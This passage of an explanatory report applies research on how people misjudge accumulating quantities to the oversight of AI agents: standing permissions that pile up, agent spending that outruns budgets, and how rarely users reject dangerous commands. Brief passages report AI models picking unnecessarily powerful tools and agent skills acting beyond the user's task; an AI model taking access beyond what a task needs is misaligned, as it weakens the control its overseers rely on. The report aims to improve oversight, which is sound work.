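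Not every mistake favoured delay. About 7.5% of participants thought that emissions had to fall below uptake to make up for past emissions, which would have made the stock shrink instead of levelling off. Another 17% argued from what they knew about topics such as deforestation and population growth, and didn't really address the scenario.

Sterner and colleagues also tried to test whether people who understood accumulation were more supportive of strong policy. They couldn't, because too few people disagreed: 93% of the 167 participants who gave a view wanted strong action immediately. The result does show that people can favour strong cuts without being able to solve the task, at least if they care enough about sustainability to take a course in it.

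Policy is also usually made by groups. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018) found in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* that groups did better than individuals on the climate task, so the individual error rate may overstate how often a committee would make the error.

### Holding a tank at four gallons

People who control a stock can act, see what happens and adjust, so they don't have to predict its whole path. Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Slope of Inflow Impacts Dynamic Decision Making*, studied this with the Dynamic Stocks and Flows task, a computer game about a water tank. The game sets one inflow and one outflow, and the player sets another of each.

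The tank started with 2 gallons, and players had to hold it at 4, give or take 0.1, for 100 periods. After each move they saw the new level and the flows that had led to it, and they earned a bonus whenever the level was within the target range. The game's own outflow was always zero. Its inflow either rose in a straight line from about 2 gallons a period to 10 or fell from 10 to about 2. Both versions added 604 gallons, and nobody told the 32 players what pattern to expect.

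A simple rule that works for both versions is to drain as much as the game added last period, plus whatever the tank holds above 4 gallons. Because the inflow changes by only 0.08 gallons a period, a player following this rule would never be more than 0.08 gallons off target once the first inflow was known (calculated here). A player who watched only the level and drained just the excess would end each period too high by the amount of that period's inflow.

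In a second experiment, 30 other players faced inflows that changed along a curve. The rising inflow climbed steeply and then flattened out, and the falling inflow was its mirror image. The table shows the average level over the first 50 periods, when the target was 4 gallons.

| Inflow | Inflow in the first period | Average level, first 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, straight line | 2.1 gallons | 4.4 gallons |
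| Falling, straight line | 10 gallons | 7.6 gallons |
| Rising, curve | 0 gallons | 4.8 gallons |
| Falling, curve | 10 gallons | 7.9 gallons |

Dutt and Gonzalez conclude that people control a system better when its inflow is rising than when it is falling. This would matter for stocks like the permissions in the opening example, whose inflow falls every week.

However, the two falling inflows also started much higher. In the straight-line experiment, a player who did nothing in the first period ended it with 4.1 gallons, already within the target range, if the inflow was rising, and with 12 gallons if it was falling. The second experiment also suggests that the start was the problem. Its falling inflow slipped only from 10 to about 8.5 gallons over the first 50 periods, then fell steeply near the end. Dutt and Gonzalez had expected players to struggle near the end, but the players struggled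 at the beginning. An experiment that varied the inflow's direction and starting size separately could settle this.

Players improved a lot with practice. In the second half of the straight-line experiment, both groups averaged about 4.2 gallons (calculated here), and in the second half of the other experiment the two groups' levels no longer differed detectably. The players' outflows had also come to follow the inflow closely, which matters because an average can conceal misses on both sides of the target. So people can learn to control a stock when they see its level and get feedback after every move. But the players needed dozens of rounds, and someone who reviews a process once a week would take almost a year to complete 50 reviews.

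Learning to predict a stock doesn't always lead to safer decisions either. *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (2026) describes an experiment on subway flooding in which participants predicted water levels over ten episodes. Their predictions were most accurate by the sixth episode, but they had also begun to take more risks. In the seventh, the water trapped trains 44 times, more than in any other episode. After that, participants overestimated the danger.

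### Do better test scores mean better stock management?

Researchers had long assumed that people who misunderstand accumulation would be worse at managing stocks. Jürgen Strohhecker of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management tested this by giving the same people a paper test and a management game.

Strohhecker's *Does a Better Understanding of Accumulation Indeed Predict a Higher Performance* reports a pilot study in which 26 business students managed a shop's stock of televisions for 25 weeks. Orders took four weeks to arrive, and playing cards determined how many sets customers wanted. Storing a set cost €2 a week, placing an order cost €100, and missing a sale cost €70. The paper test had eleven questions, including two that restated the store task with a bank branch in place of the shop.

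Students with better test scores did slightly worse in the game (rank correlation −0.21), the opposite of what Strohhecker had predicted. Seven students with rather poor test scores were among the best players. But with only 25 usable results, the correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). The data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.56 to +0.20 (calculated here), so they count against a strong positive link but not a weak one. The students were also unpaid and played only once, and their results depended a good deal on luck.

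Strohhecker then ran a larger study, *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, with paid students and no random demand. The students managed a factory that made pump parts, deciding how many to start producing in each of 26 weeks. Parts took several weeks to reach the warehouse, and customers who had to wait placed fewer orders afterwards. The paper test now had five tasks, including the bathtub and manufacturing tasks from the MIT study. The 79 students who took it averaged 49%.

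Starting as many parts each week as customers had ordered would have cost €146,905 in total, and 33 of the 72 students with usable results did worse. *Intelligenz oder Fähigkeiten?* ("Intelligence or skills?", Leyer and Strohhecker, 2020) describes a manager who follows almost the same rule. Relying on the correlation heuristic, the manager replaces exactly what leaves the warehouse and overlooks the shortage that builds up in the meantime. The rule is flawed, but those 33 students would have done better by following it steadily. One student with a typical result, for instance, kept changing production sharply from week to week until the end. Misjudging accumulation is therefore only one of several ways to do badly in this game.

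Students with better test scores had lower costs this time (a correlation of −0.31), but the scores explained only about 10% of the differences in their costs. Strohhecker then controlled for general intelligence, measured by a test the students took when they applied, and economic knowledge, measured by course grades. Among the 63 students with complete records, the correlation shrank from −0.28 to about −0.10 and was no longer statistically significant.

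The link may have shrunk because understanding accumulation hardly matters and intelligent students do well on both the test and the game. Or intelligence may help people manage stocks partly by helping them understand accumulation, in which case controlling for intelligence removes part of the effect Strohhecker was looking for. Controlling for course grades in subjects such as accounting and finance could do the same. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range from about −0.37 to +0.18 (calculated here), so a link as strong as the original one is still possible.

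A later study supports the second reading. In *How stock-flow failure and general cognitive ability impact performance*, Strohhecker and Leyer (2019) fitted a model in which intelligence can affect performance both directly and through stock-flow thinking, and found evidence of both. In their summary for managers, which describes 143 participants, they report that stock-flow thinking had a slightly larger direct effect than intelligence, but that intelligence had the larger effect overall because more intelligent people were also better at stock-flow thinking. People with low scores on both did badly, but very high scores brought little further benefit.

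These results suggest a real but modest link between understanding accumulation and managing stocks well. *Intelligence and (Mis)Understanding of Accumulation as Explaining Factors of Stock Management Failures*, which covers a related set of laboratory experiments, reports that the statistical model explained only about 17% of the differences in performance and concludes that earlier research had overstated the role of understanding accumulation. None of these studies trained people in stock-flow thinking and then checked whether they managed stocks better. Measuring understanding and control in the same people can't establish that better understanding leads to better control, which is an assumption of the model.

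### But people do fill bathtubs

Many people fail a test about a bathtub, but hardly anyone floods the bathroom. Researchers who study naturalistic decision making (how people decide in everyday life and at work) argue that the failures come from the artificial tests. In their view, people handle stocks well enough outside the laboratory, and the shortcuts that lead to wrong answers on paper usually work well in practice.

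Booth Sweeney and Sterman accept that people may be able to control simple physical stocks. But they argue that many important modern decisions are more like the paper tests than like running a bath, because people have to decide from abstract figures about things they can't see or touch.

In *Tangible Stock/Flow Experiments*, Größler and Strohhecker examined the first half of this argument with real water. They asked business students to quickly pour red liquid through a funnel into a beaker so that it ended up at a line marking 98 millilitres. The funnel holds some liquid back, so anyone who stops pouring when the beaker reaches the line will overshoot. Students could see all of the liquid and earned more for being accurate and fast.

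The 69 students in the analysis missed the line by an average of 21% on their first attempt and 18% on their second. Their accuracy was unrelated to their scores on a paper test of accumulation. Größler and Strohhecker conclude that handling real objects doesn't make such tasks easier, partly because students in Moxnes and Jensen's computer simulation of drinking had overshot a target blood alcohol level by a similar amount, 21%.

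That comparison mixes two measures. The drinking simulation's figure is an average overshoot, while the funnel figures count misses in both directions. On the first attempt, 31 students overshot and 35 fell short. If overshoots and shortfalls offset each other, as in the simulation's average, the students on average poured only about 6% too much on the first attempt and 7% on the second (calculated here). Students who ignored the liquid in the funnel would have overshot, so the 35 who fell short must have made some other mistake, such as misjudging how much they had poured in a few seconds.

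The funnel also makes the beaker harder to fill than a bath. Someone running a bath can watch the level and turn off the tap when it is high enough, without knowing how fast the water is running or how long the tap has been on. The students had to stop pouring before the beaker showed the result, so they had to estimate how much was still to come.

The objection therefore holds for people who can see the level and act on it in time, but not for a supervisor who sees only rates and has to infer the total. Even a display of the total can mislead if enough hasn't yet been added, like the liquid still in the funnel. For example, a count of permissions in force leaves out approved requests that the system hasn't yet activated.

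### Direct evidence about people who supervise AI

No experiment published between 2024 and late 2026 appears to have tested how well people judge an accumulating quantity while supervising AI agents or other automation. Several 2026 studies examine related questions.

The closest paper is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which deals with actions that are harmless individually but not in combination. For instance, an agent might have permission to read customer records and to send email, but not to email the records to an outsider. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other linked earlier actions to show what they added up to.

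A reviewer in this experiment has to remember past actions, as someone judging a stock does. But the actions are steps towards a forbidden result, not a quantity with an inflow and an outflow. A reviewer could be good at spotting the last step and still wrongly believe that the number of permissions in force falls whenever weekly grants fall.

Other researchers have had people judge an agent's actions one at a time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants dealt with 18 actions, 11 that the agent needed for its task and 7 that went too far. They then reviewed the actions the agent had carried out and marked each as fine, unwanted or uncertain. This method can show whether people accept individual actions they shouldn't, but not whether they know how much access an agent has built up over several months.

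People also have trouble checking an agent's work after the fact. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that, across three user studies, participants missed small but consequential errors when they read a detailed record of the agent's steps. A new interface made them faster at finding errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a new display works, which matters for any future test of displays for accumulating quantities.

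Supervisors may also check too rarely to notice a total slowly rising. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners watched agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. If a stock grows only slightly each week, supervisors have little reason to look more closely in any particular week.

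Supervisors of AI-run processes probably make the same error as the people in the experiments when they judge how permissions, spending or code errors accumulate, but this is an untested inference. The error is most likely where supervisors see rates without a total and find out late that they were wrong, and least likely where the total is on the screen and they can act on it immediately.

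## How do permissions given to AI agents build up?

People who grant permissions to AI agents usually deal with each request as it comes, without seeing how many earlier permissions are still in force, because few tools show this.

An agent can get a standing permission in several ways. When an agent asks to run a command, the user can often choose "always allow" instead of allowing it once. A user can give the agent an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for one service. An administrator can set up a service account, which gives the agent an identity and rights of its own. Someone can also connect a tool, such as a mail program, that comes with its own login.

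A single permission can give an agent much more access than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With an older type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

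Permissions leave the stock when they expire, when someone revokes them, or when someone deletes the account or resource they belong to. But services may keep accepting a revoked token for a while, and a connected tool may keep a copy. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking a permission stops an agent from retrying a request but doesn't establish what happened to the first attempt.

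Permissions build up because people are prompted to grant them but rarely to revoke them. An agent that lacks a permission stops and asks for it, and the task waits until someone answers, but an agent with a permission it no longer needs carries on as normal. Anyone who revokes that permission risks breaking something and sees no immediate benefit. In the user study behind *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. That reduces the inflow of new permissions but leaves earlier ones in place.

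Agent products make revoking permissions even harder. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent systems and found that "always allow" choices mostly widen an agent's access with no matching way to narrow it. They name two systems that let users narrow access, and an appendix adds a third, in which users can do so by editing a settings file. None of the 21 showed users how far their approvals had widened access over a session.

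Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, are more positive about commercial products. They tried five and found that most let users change permissions later. The two reviews cover different products and may differ on whether a settings page counts. Michael and Roesner also found an exception in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, which offered no way to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session still had it when reopened. Of the 21 research proposals they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

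### Half the grants, twice the exposure

Suppose a company starts with no standing permissions, then grants its agents 20 a week and revokes 5. The total rises by 15 a week and reaches 390 after 26 weeks. The company then halves its grants to 10 a week. It still grants 5 more than it revokes each week, so the total keeps rising and reaches 520 by week 52. A manager who saw only the weekly grants might think the agents' access had halved.

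The agents' exposure over a period depends on how many permissions were in force and for how long. It is measured in permission-weeks, where one permission-week is one permission in force for one week. On a graph of total permissions over time, exposure is the area under the line. For the first half-year, that area is a triangle of ½ × 26 × 390 = 5,070 permission-weeks. In the second half-year, the total averages 455, so exposure is 26 × 455 = 11,830 permission-weeks. Exposure more than doubled from the first half-year to the second, although the company granted half as many permissions in the second.

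Adding up grants minus revocations gives the total number of permissions, and adding up that total week by week gives the exposure. If grants exceed revocations by a constant n per week and the total starts at zero, the total after t weeks is nt and the exposure is ½nt², so doubling the time quadruples the exposure.

This is why halving the grants did so little. Even if the total had stayed at 390, the second half-year would have added 10,140 permission-weeks. The table compares the company's choice with some alternatives.

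| What the company does | In force at week 52 | Permission-weeks, weeks 27 to 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 780 | 15,210 |
| Halves its grants after week 26 | 520 | 11,830 |
| Keeps granting 20 a week, but revokes an extra 195 permissions at week 26 | 585 | 10,140 |
| Has every grant expire after four weeks from the start, with no other removals, and halves its grants after week 26 | 40 | 1,120 |

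Halving the grants reduces exposure in the second half-year by 22%. A one-off clean-up that removes half of the permissions reduces exposure by a third, but leaves more permissions in force at the end than halving the grants does, because the weekly flows haven't changed.

Expiry makes a much bigger difference. With 20 grants a week that each last four weeks, the total settles at 80, as Little's law predicts. When grants are halved to 10 a week, the total falls to 40 within four weeks. The correlation heuristic, which assumes that the total follows the grants, is therefore nearly right in this case, although it is badly wrong when permissions last indefinitely. Expiry makes the heuristic much less harmful even if nobody understands accumulation any better.

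### What people approve

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by Anthropic, reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Another Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the difference may not be a trend.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval. But when Anthropic had a research firm show one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers during a coding session, only 13.6% rejected it. About 17% rejected it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.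 Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check.

Approving a request once adds nothing to the stock of standing permissions, so the buildup depends on how often people give approvals that last. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent had at some point either told it not to ask again about a type of command or switched off permission requests altogether. These figures count people, so they don't show how many rules each person has or how many they delete.

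More experienced users let AI agents act without approval more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble.

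Some of this difference may come from who the users are rather than how experienced they are. The auto-approval data cover only users who joined after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in mid-February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day (calculated here), so these were unusually heavy users. Interrupting an agent more often doesn't offset the growth in standing permissions, because an interruption stops what the agent is doing without revoking any permissions.

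People may give lasting approvals without wanting them to last. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and shouldn't by themselves count as a wish to approve the same thing in future. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. Reports of problems can't show how common this is among all users.

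Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions instead of asking the user. This should slow the growth of standing rules, since users see fewer permission requests, but it doesn't remove existing rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, but they stay in the settings file and take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

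### Rights that nobody uses

Measurements of cloud software suggest that many permissions in force are not in regular use, so a growing total does not necessarily mean that agents are doing more work. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the permissions of 789 open-source applications with what their code does. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% had more than they needed. These applications were not AI agents, but agents often use the same kinds of accounts and access rules. The analysis can miss some of what a program does, so a few of the permissions it classed as unnecessary may be needed.

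The best available count for agents covers skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590, or about 10%, took actions beyond what the user's task required. This figure isn't comparable with the 47.7% because it concerns what a skill does, not what its owner has granted. Agents can also choose more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 AI models picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

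Neither count tracks permissions over time, so neither shows how much of the excess accumulated. An application may have had eight unnecessary permissions from its first day. To measure accumulation, researchers would need to record when each permission began, when the agent last used it and when it ended.

Access can also grow when nobody grants anything. Many applications use sets of permissions that the cloud provider maintains. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe how, in December 2021, Amazon mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a set meant only for viewing information about those files. Similarly, a token that covers every repository a user can reach will presumably cover any they create later. A log of the company's own grants would not show either kind of growth.

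### Expiry and access reviews

Some services already offer permissions that expire. For example, GitHub can issue tokens that last an hour and work only for named repositories. Parkinson and colleagues propose making expiring permissions the default for AI agents. An agent would keep a small set of permanent permissions and borrow anything else for a limited time, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. It could also return a borrowed permission early.

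They would also limit exposure directly by giving each agent a budget that is used up as it holds borrowed permissions. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed. In their example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. A read permission uses at least one unit a minute and a write permission at least three. Over an hour, an agent could use no more than 900 units without its owner's approval, enough to hold at most five write permissions the whole time. The budget therefore limits the combined time an agent can hold its permissions, while expiry limits how long each one lasts.

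The drawback of expiry is that people have to renew the permissions they still need. The total of 80 in the earlier example is correct only if the 20 weekly grants include renewals. If the company's agents permanently need 100 permissions, four-week expiry means 25 renewals a week for those alone. People who approve 97% of requests would probably approve most renewals too, and the extra requests could make them less careful about requests for new permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that when an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, its owner should consider making it permanent. They warn that these permanent permissions can also build up, even if each one is reasonable.

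In an access review, someone periodically checks the permissions in force and removes those no longer needed. Suppose the company keeps granting 20 a week and revoking 5, but every 13 weeks a review also removes half of what is in force. The total eventually swings between 195 just after a review and 390 just before the next. The reviews prevent unlimited growth, but the total stays well above the 80 that four-week expiry would give.

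There is little evidence on how well either measure works for AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a small simulation, using numbers they chose themselves, and leave testing it to future research. Yeboah-Duako and Datta provide some evidence that removing unused permissions is fairly safe. They cut the permissions of four applications down to what the code seemed to need and tested 31 functions. Some tests couldn't run properly, but only one function broke because of the cuts. However, a program worked out what to remove, and a person going through a list from memory might do worse.

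It is also unclear whether human reviewers would look closely. The testers' 13.6% is discouraging, but reviewing permissions may be more like reviewing plans, which users rejected 39% of the time, since people would make one considered decision instead of being interrupted dozens of times a day. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents' permissions.

### Permissions that differ in danger

A count of permissions gives equal weight to the right to read a public web page and the right to delete a customer database. If most of the company's 520 permissions were like the first, the rise from 390 might hardly matter. The count can also depend on how someone wrote the rules. The 789 cloud applications had 538,390 permissions between them, but about 98% (calculated here) belonged to the 184 applications that used wildcards, which grant a whole group of permissions in one line. Replacing a few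 of those lines would change the total more than years of revoking permissions elsewhere.

The number of permissions also doesn't determine how dangerous they are. Twelve of the applications held permissions that could help someone hide their activity, for example by switching off logging, and none of the twelve needed them. A dozen permissions like these deserve more attention than thousands of harmless ones.

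One response is to weight each permission by what it allows. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing who has access. If a company revokes 20 administrator rights and grants 100 read rights, its permission count rises by 80 but its weighted total falls by 80. The weights are arbitrary and don't reflect how sensitive the data are, which Parkinson and colleagues handle separately. They also don't capture the risk from permissions that are harmless individually but not in combination.

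Weighting permissions changes what a company adds up, but the total is still a stock, so it can keep rising even as the company grants fewer new permissions. Keeping a separate running total for each kind of permission would avoid most of the problem with a raw count, and nobody would have to agree on weights.

Another limitation of permission-weeks is that they measure opportunity rather than harm. Doubling them doubles the expected harm only if every permission is equally likely to cause the same damage in any given week. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using its models through its public API, the interface for outside developers, were irreversible. That estimate relies on Claude's own classification and covers only what agents did, not what their permissions allowed. An agent may go a year without using its permission to delete a database. An expiry date on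 that permission offers little protection, because deleting the database takes only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval each time.

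## How does spending by AI agents get ahead of its budget?

A company can't take back money it has spent the way it can revoke a permission. Apart from refunds and credits, the total spent in a budget period has an inflow but no outflow, so it never falls until it resets to zero at the start of the next period. A budget limits this total, but cost charts often don't show it.

Many companies plot the agents' cost per day, which is the inflow to total spending. Companies also track the price per token. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge for each one that a model reads or writes. The daily cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the agents use that day, so you can't tell from the price alone how fast total spending is growing.

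### Halving the daily cost

Suppose a team has $30,000 for a 30-day month, and its agents cost $2,000 a day for the first ten days. The team then halves the cost to $1,000 a day. The daily chart shows a clear improvement, but the team has already spent $20,000, and the remaining $10,000 lasts only ten more days. The money runs out on day 20, five days later than it would have without the cut. To make the budget last the month, the team would have had to cut spending to $500 a day.

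Someone can make this mistake just by forgetting the $20,000, even if they don't believe that total spending fell. Similarly, 50 of the MIT students seem to have forgotten the people who were already in the store.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

AI prices have fallen fast. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026).

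An 80% price cut lowers the bill only if usage grows less than fivefold. Usage has often grown faster than prices have fallen. A brief by the consultancy Bain found that token prices halved in the year from December 2024, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450% (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). At half the price and 5.5 times the tokens, the bill is 2.75 times as large (calculated here).

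### Agents that start faster than they finish

Spending can also speed up even when a company starts the same number of agents every day. Suppose it starts ten a day but only six finish each day, perhaps because some keep retrying tasks they can't complete. Each running agent costs $50 a day. The number running grows by four a day, so by day 30 there are 120, and that day costs $6,000.

Two stocks are building up here. The number of running agents sets the daily cost, and the daily cost adds to total spending. On day n there are 4n agents running, which cost $200n, so after n days the company has spent

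200 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 100n(n + 1)

dollars. After 30 days that comes to $93,000, of which the company spent $24,000 in the first 15 days and $69,000 in the last 15.

If all launches stopped on day 30, the 120 agents already running would still take 20 days to clear, at six a day, and cost another $57,000. Limiting how long each agent may run, like putting an expiry date on a permission, would work better. With a three-day limit from the start, at most 30 agents could run at once, and no day would cost more than $1,500.

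### Costs that show up late

These examples assume people can see each day's costs on the same day. If cost data arrive 24 hours late, an agent stuck in a loop that costs $200 an hour spends $4,800 before anyone can see the first charge. Little's law applies here too, because the costs that the agent has run up but the provider hasn't yet reported are a stock, with an inflow of $200 an hour and a residence time of 24 hours.

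Delays of this length are normal in cloud computing. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, typically updates the figures in its budget tool every 8 to 12 hours. It warns customers that costs may pass their threshold before the notification arrives and may keep rising afterwards. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that actual costs usually appear within a day but can take longer. Google can act sooner by using estimates. The spending caps announced in Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* take effect about ten minutes late, and customers pay for whatever they use in the meantime.

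An alert also does nothing until someone reads it. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) describes an email that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and goes unread until Monday. The table shows how much the $200-an-hour loop would spend during each delay.

| Delay | Length | Spent in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cap on Gemini API spending | About 10 minutes | About $33 |
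| Time between AWS budget updates | 8 to 12 hours | $1,600 to $2,400 |
| Google Cloud's reports of actual costs | About a day | About $4,800 |
| Email sent at the end of Saturday, read at 9 a.m. on Monday | 33 hours | $6,600 |

These delays can add up, because the email goes out only after the cost data arrive. AWS's daily alerts are also delayed, because they depend on the previous day's total spending. A loop that starts just after midnight therefore runs for at least 24 hours before it can trigger one.

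### Alerts and hard caps

An alert leaves the agents running, while a hard cap shuts off the service they use. Customers can easily confuse the two because providers may call both budgets. The hosting company Vercel warns that setting a budget doesn't stop usage unless customers also turn on a setting that pauses their projects. Google Cloud's alerts can also come later than its caps, because the caps use fast estimates, while budgets that only send alerts use actual costs, which take longer to arrive.

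A warning at a given percentage of the budget is based on total spending, so it avoids the problem with daily charts. But it doesn't show how fast the rest of the money will go. Google's spend cap budgets send alerts at 50%, 80% and 100%. With a $30,000 budget, the company with the growing fleet would pass 50% on day 12, reach 80% at the end of day 15 and run out on day 17. Someone who got the first alert and assumed the second half of the money would last as long as the first would expect to have until about day 24.

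A forecast could correct for this, but AWS needs about five weeks of data before it can send forecast-based alerts, so a new project would get none in its first month. Alerts based on actual costs go out only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold, so a customer who misses one won't get a reminder.

InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that Google Cloud made hard caps generally available in November 2026, but only for four services, including the Gemini API. Each cap covers one service in one project, so a company with agents in several projects needs several caps, and nothing limits their sum. Requests already under way when a cap takes effect run to completion, and the customer pays for them. If an administrator lifts a cap so work can resume, the cap won't take effect again that month unless someone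 also raises the amount.

AWS is releasing a spending cap that pauses a whole project, so far to a limited number of customers. Customers can add earlier controls. One stops new resources from starting about seven days before the project would reach its limit, but leaves running ones on. In the fleet example, that would mean stopping launches while 120 agents kept working. A stronger control pauses the most expensive running resources about four days before the limit.

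Caps also have drawbacks. AWS describes reaching a limit as disruptive, and it permanently deletes a paused project's data if nobody acts within 90 days. Its stronger early control can delete a customer's custom AI model, forcing the customer to retrain it. A company might reasonably prefer an alert to a cap for a system its customers depend on, provided someone is always available to respond.

### Budgets and bills in 2026

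Some people now use agents heavily enough to exhaust a $30,000 budget in days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) valued agent use by the company's median researcher at $2,400 a day in October, a rate at which $30,000 would last twelve and a half days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August, when the top tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000 a day. The median's fourfold rise in about two months fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

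OpenAI used list prices for these figures, but it runs its own models, so they don't show what it paid. Its researchers are also far from typical. The OpenAI median comes to roughly $50,000 over 21 working days, while even the businesses that used AI most spent around $7,500 per employee a month, according to Ramp AI Index data cited in *Futurism*'s *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

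Uber is the best-documented case of an organisation using up its budget early. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, three times the planned average rate. Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed (Bloomberg, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). This cap limits each person's monthly spending on a tool but not the company's total spending. A thousand employees with two tools each could still spend $3 million a month.

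In August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, announced that the company's cost per token had fallen even though four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools. Naga also wrote that costs had not risen with adoption the way one might expect. Rogelberg points out that Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. Without that figure, the lower cost per token doesn't show whether the total bill went down. Naga also listed among the improvements that engineers could now see their costs per hour, which is another rate.

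The US Army brought back limits on AI token use in July after troops used up their allowances faster than expected, according to *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale, 2026).

Runaway bills also happen on a smaller scale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, the software company Maxio's chief executive, wasted $1,000 in one weekend. In *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (2026), the programmer Steven Yue describes a demo website where Google's Gemini model generated every page as it loaded. Each page had new links, which a Google web crawler kept following. This cost about $20 a day in July, and Yue noticed only when a card statement showed a $600 charge.

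### Other reasons for overspending

None of these reports contains evidence that someone saw the daily costs or the token price and drew the wrong conclusion about the total. Yue, for example, hadn't been looking at the costs. Without such evidence, an overrun doesn't show that anyone misjudged accumulation.

Some companies meant to spend heavily. Uber ranked teams by how much they used AI tools, so it wanted high usage, even if it didn't mean to exhaust the budget. Landymore (2026) reports in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said computing costs his team far more than its employees do. A manager who thinks the work is worth the money may knowingly go over budget. It is harder to tell whether the money was well spent. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that the company couldn't yet link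 its AI use to more useful features for customers.

Leaderboards are also a sign that nobody was responsible for the bill. An engineer who climbs the ranking by using more tokens benefits personally, while the cost falls on a budget that someone else manages. The engineer may fully understand how the total is growing and still have no reason to slow it down.

Poor forecasts are probably the simplest explanation for budgets that run out within months. OpenAI reports that median use of its coding agent, Codex, was 56 times as high in its research department in June 2026 as in November 2025, and 27 times as high in engineering. Few annual budgets would have allowed for that. Suppose a company expects to spend $100,000 a month and sets aside $1.2 million for the year. If its use doubles every month, it spends $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000 in the first three months and needs $800,000 in the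 fourth, but only $500,000 is left. Uber's budget also ran out in the fourth month, but Uber hasn't published monthly figures that would show whether its spending followed this pattern.

The company in this example misjudged how fast its use would grow, which is a different mistake from misjudging how monthly costs add up. The correlation heuristic would do this company little harm until its spending stopped doubling.

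## How do undetected errors build up in AI-generated code?

A latent error is a fault in the code that nobody has found. Latent errors enter when developers merge a change into the main version of a program, and they leave when someone finds and fixes them. Nobody can look up the number of latent errors as they could the number of permissions in force or the amount a company has spent, because an error stops being latent once someone finds it.

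### Better changes, more errors

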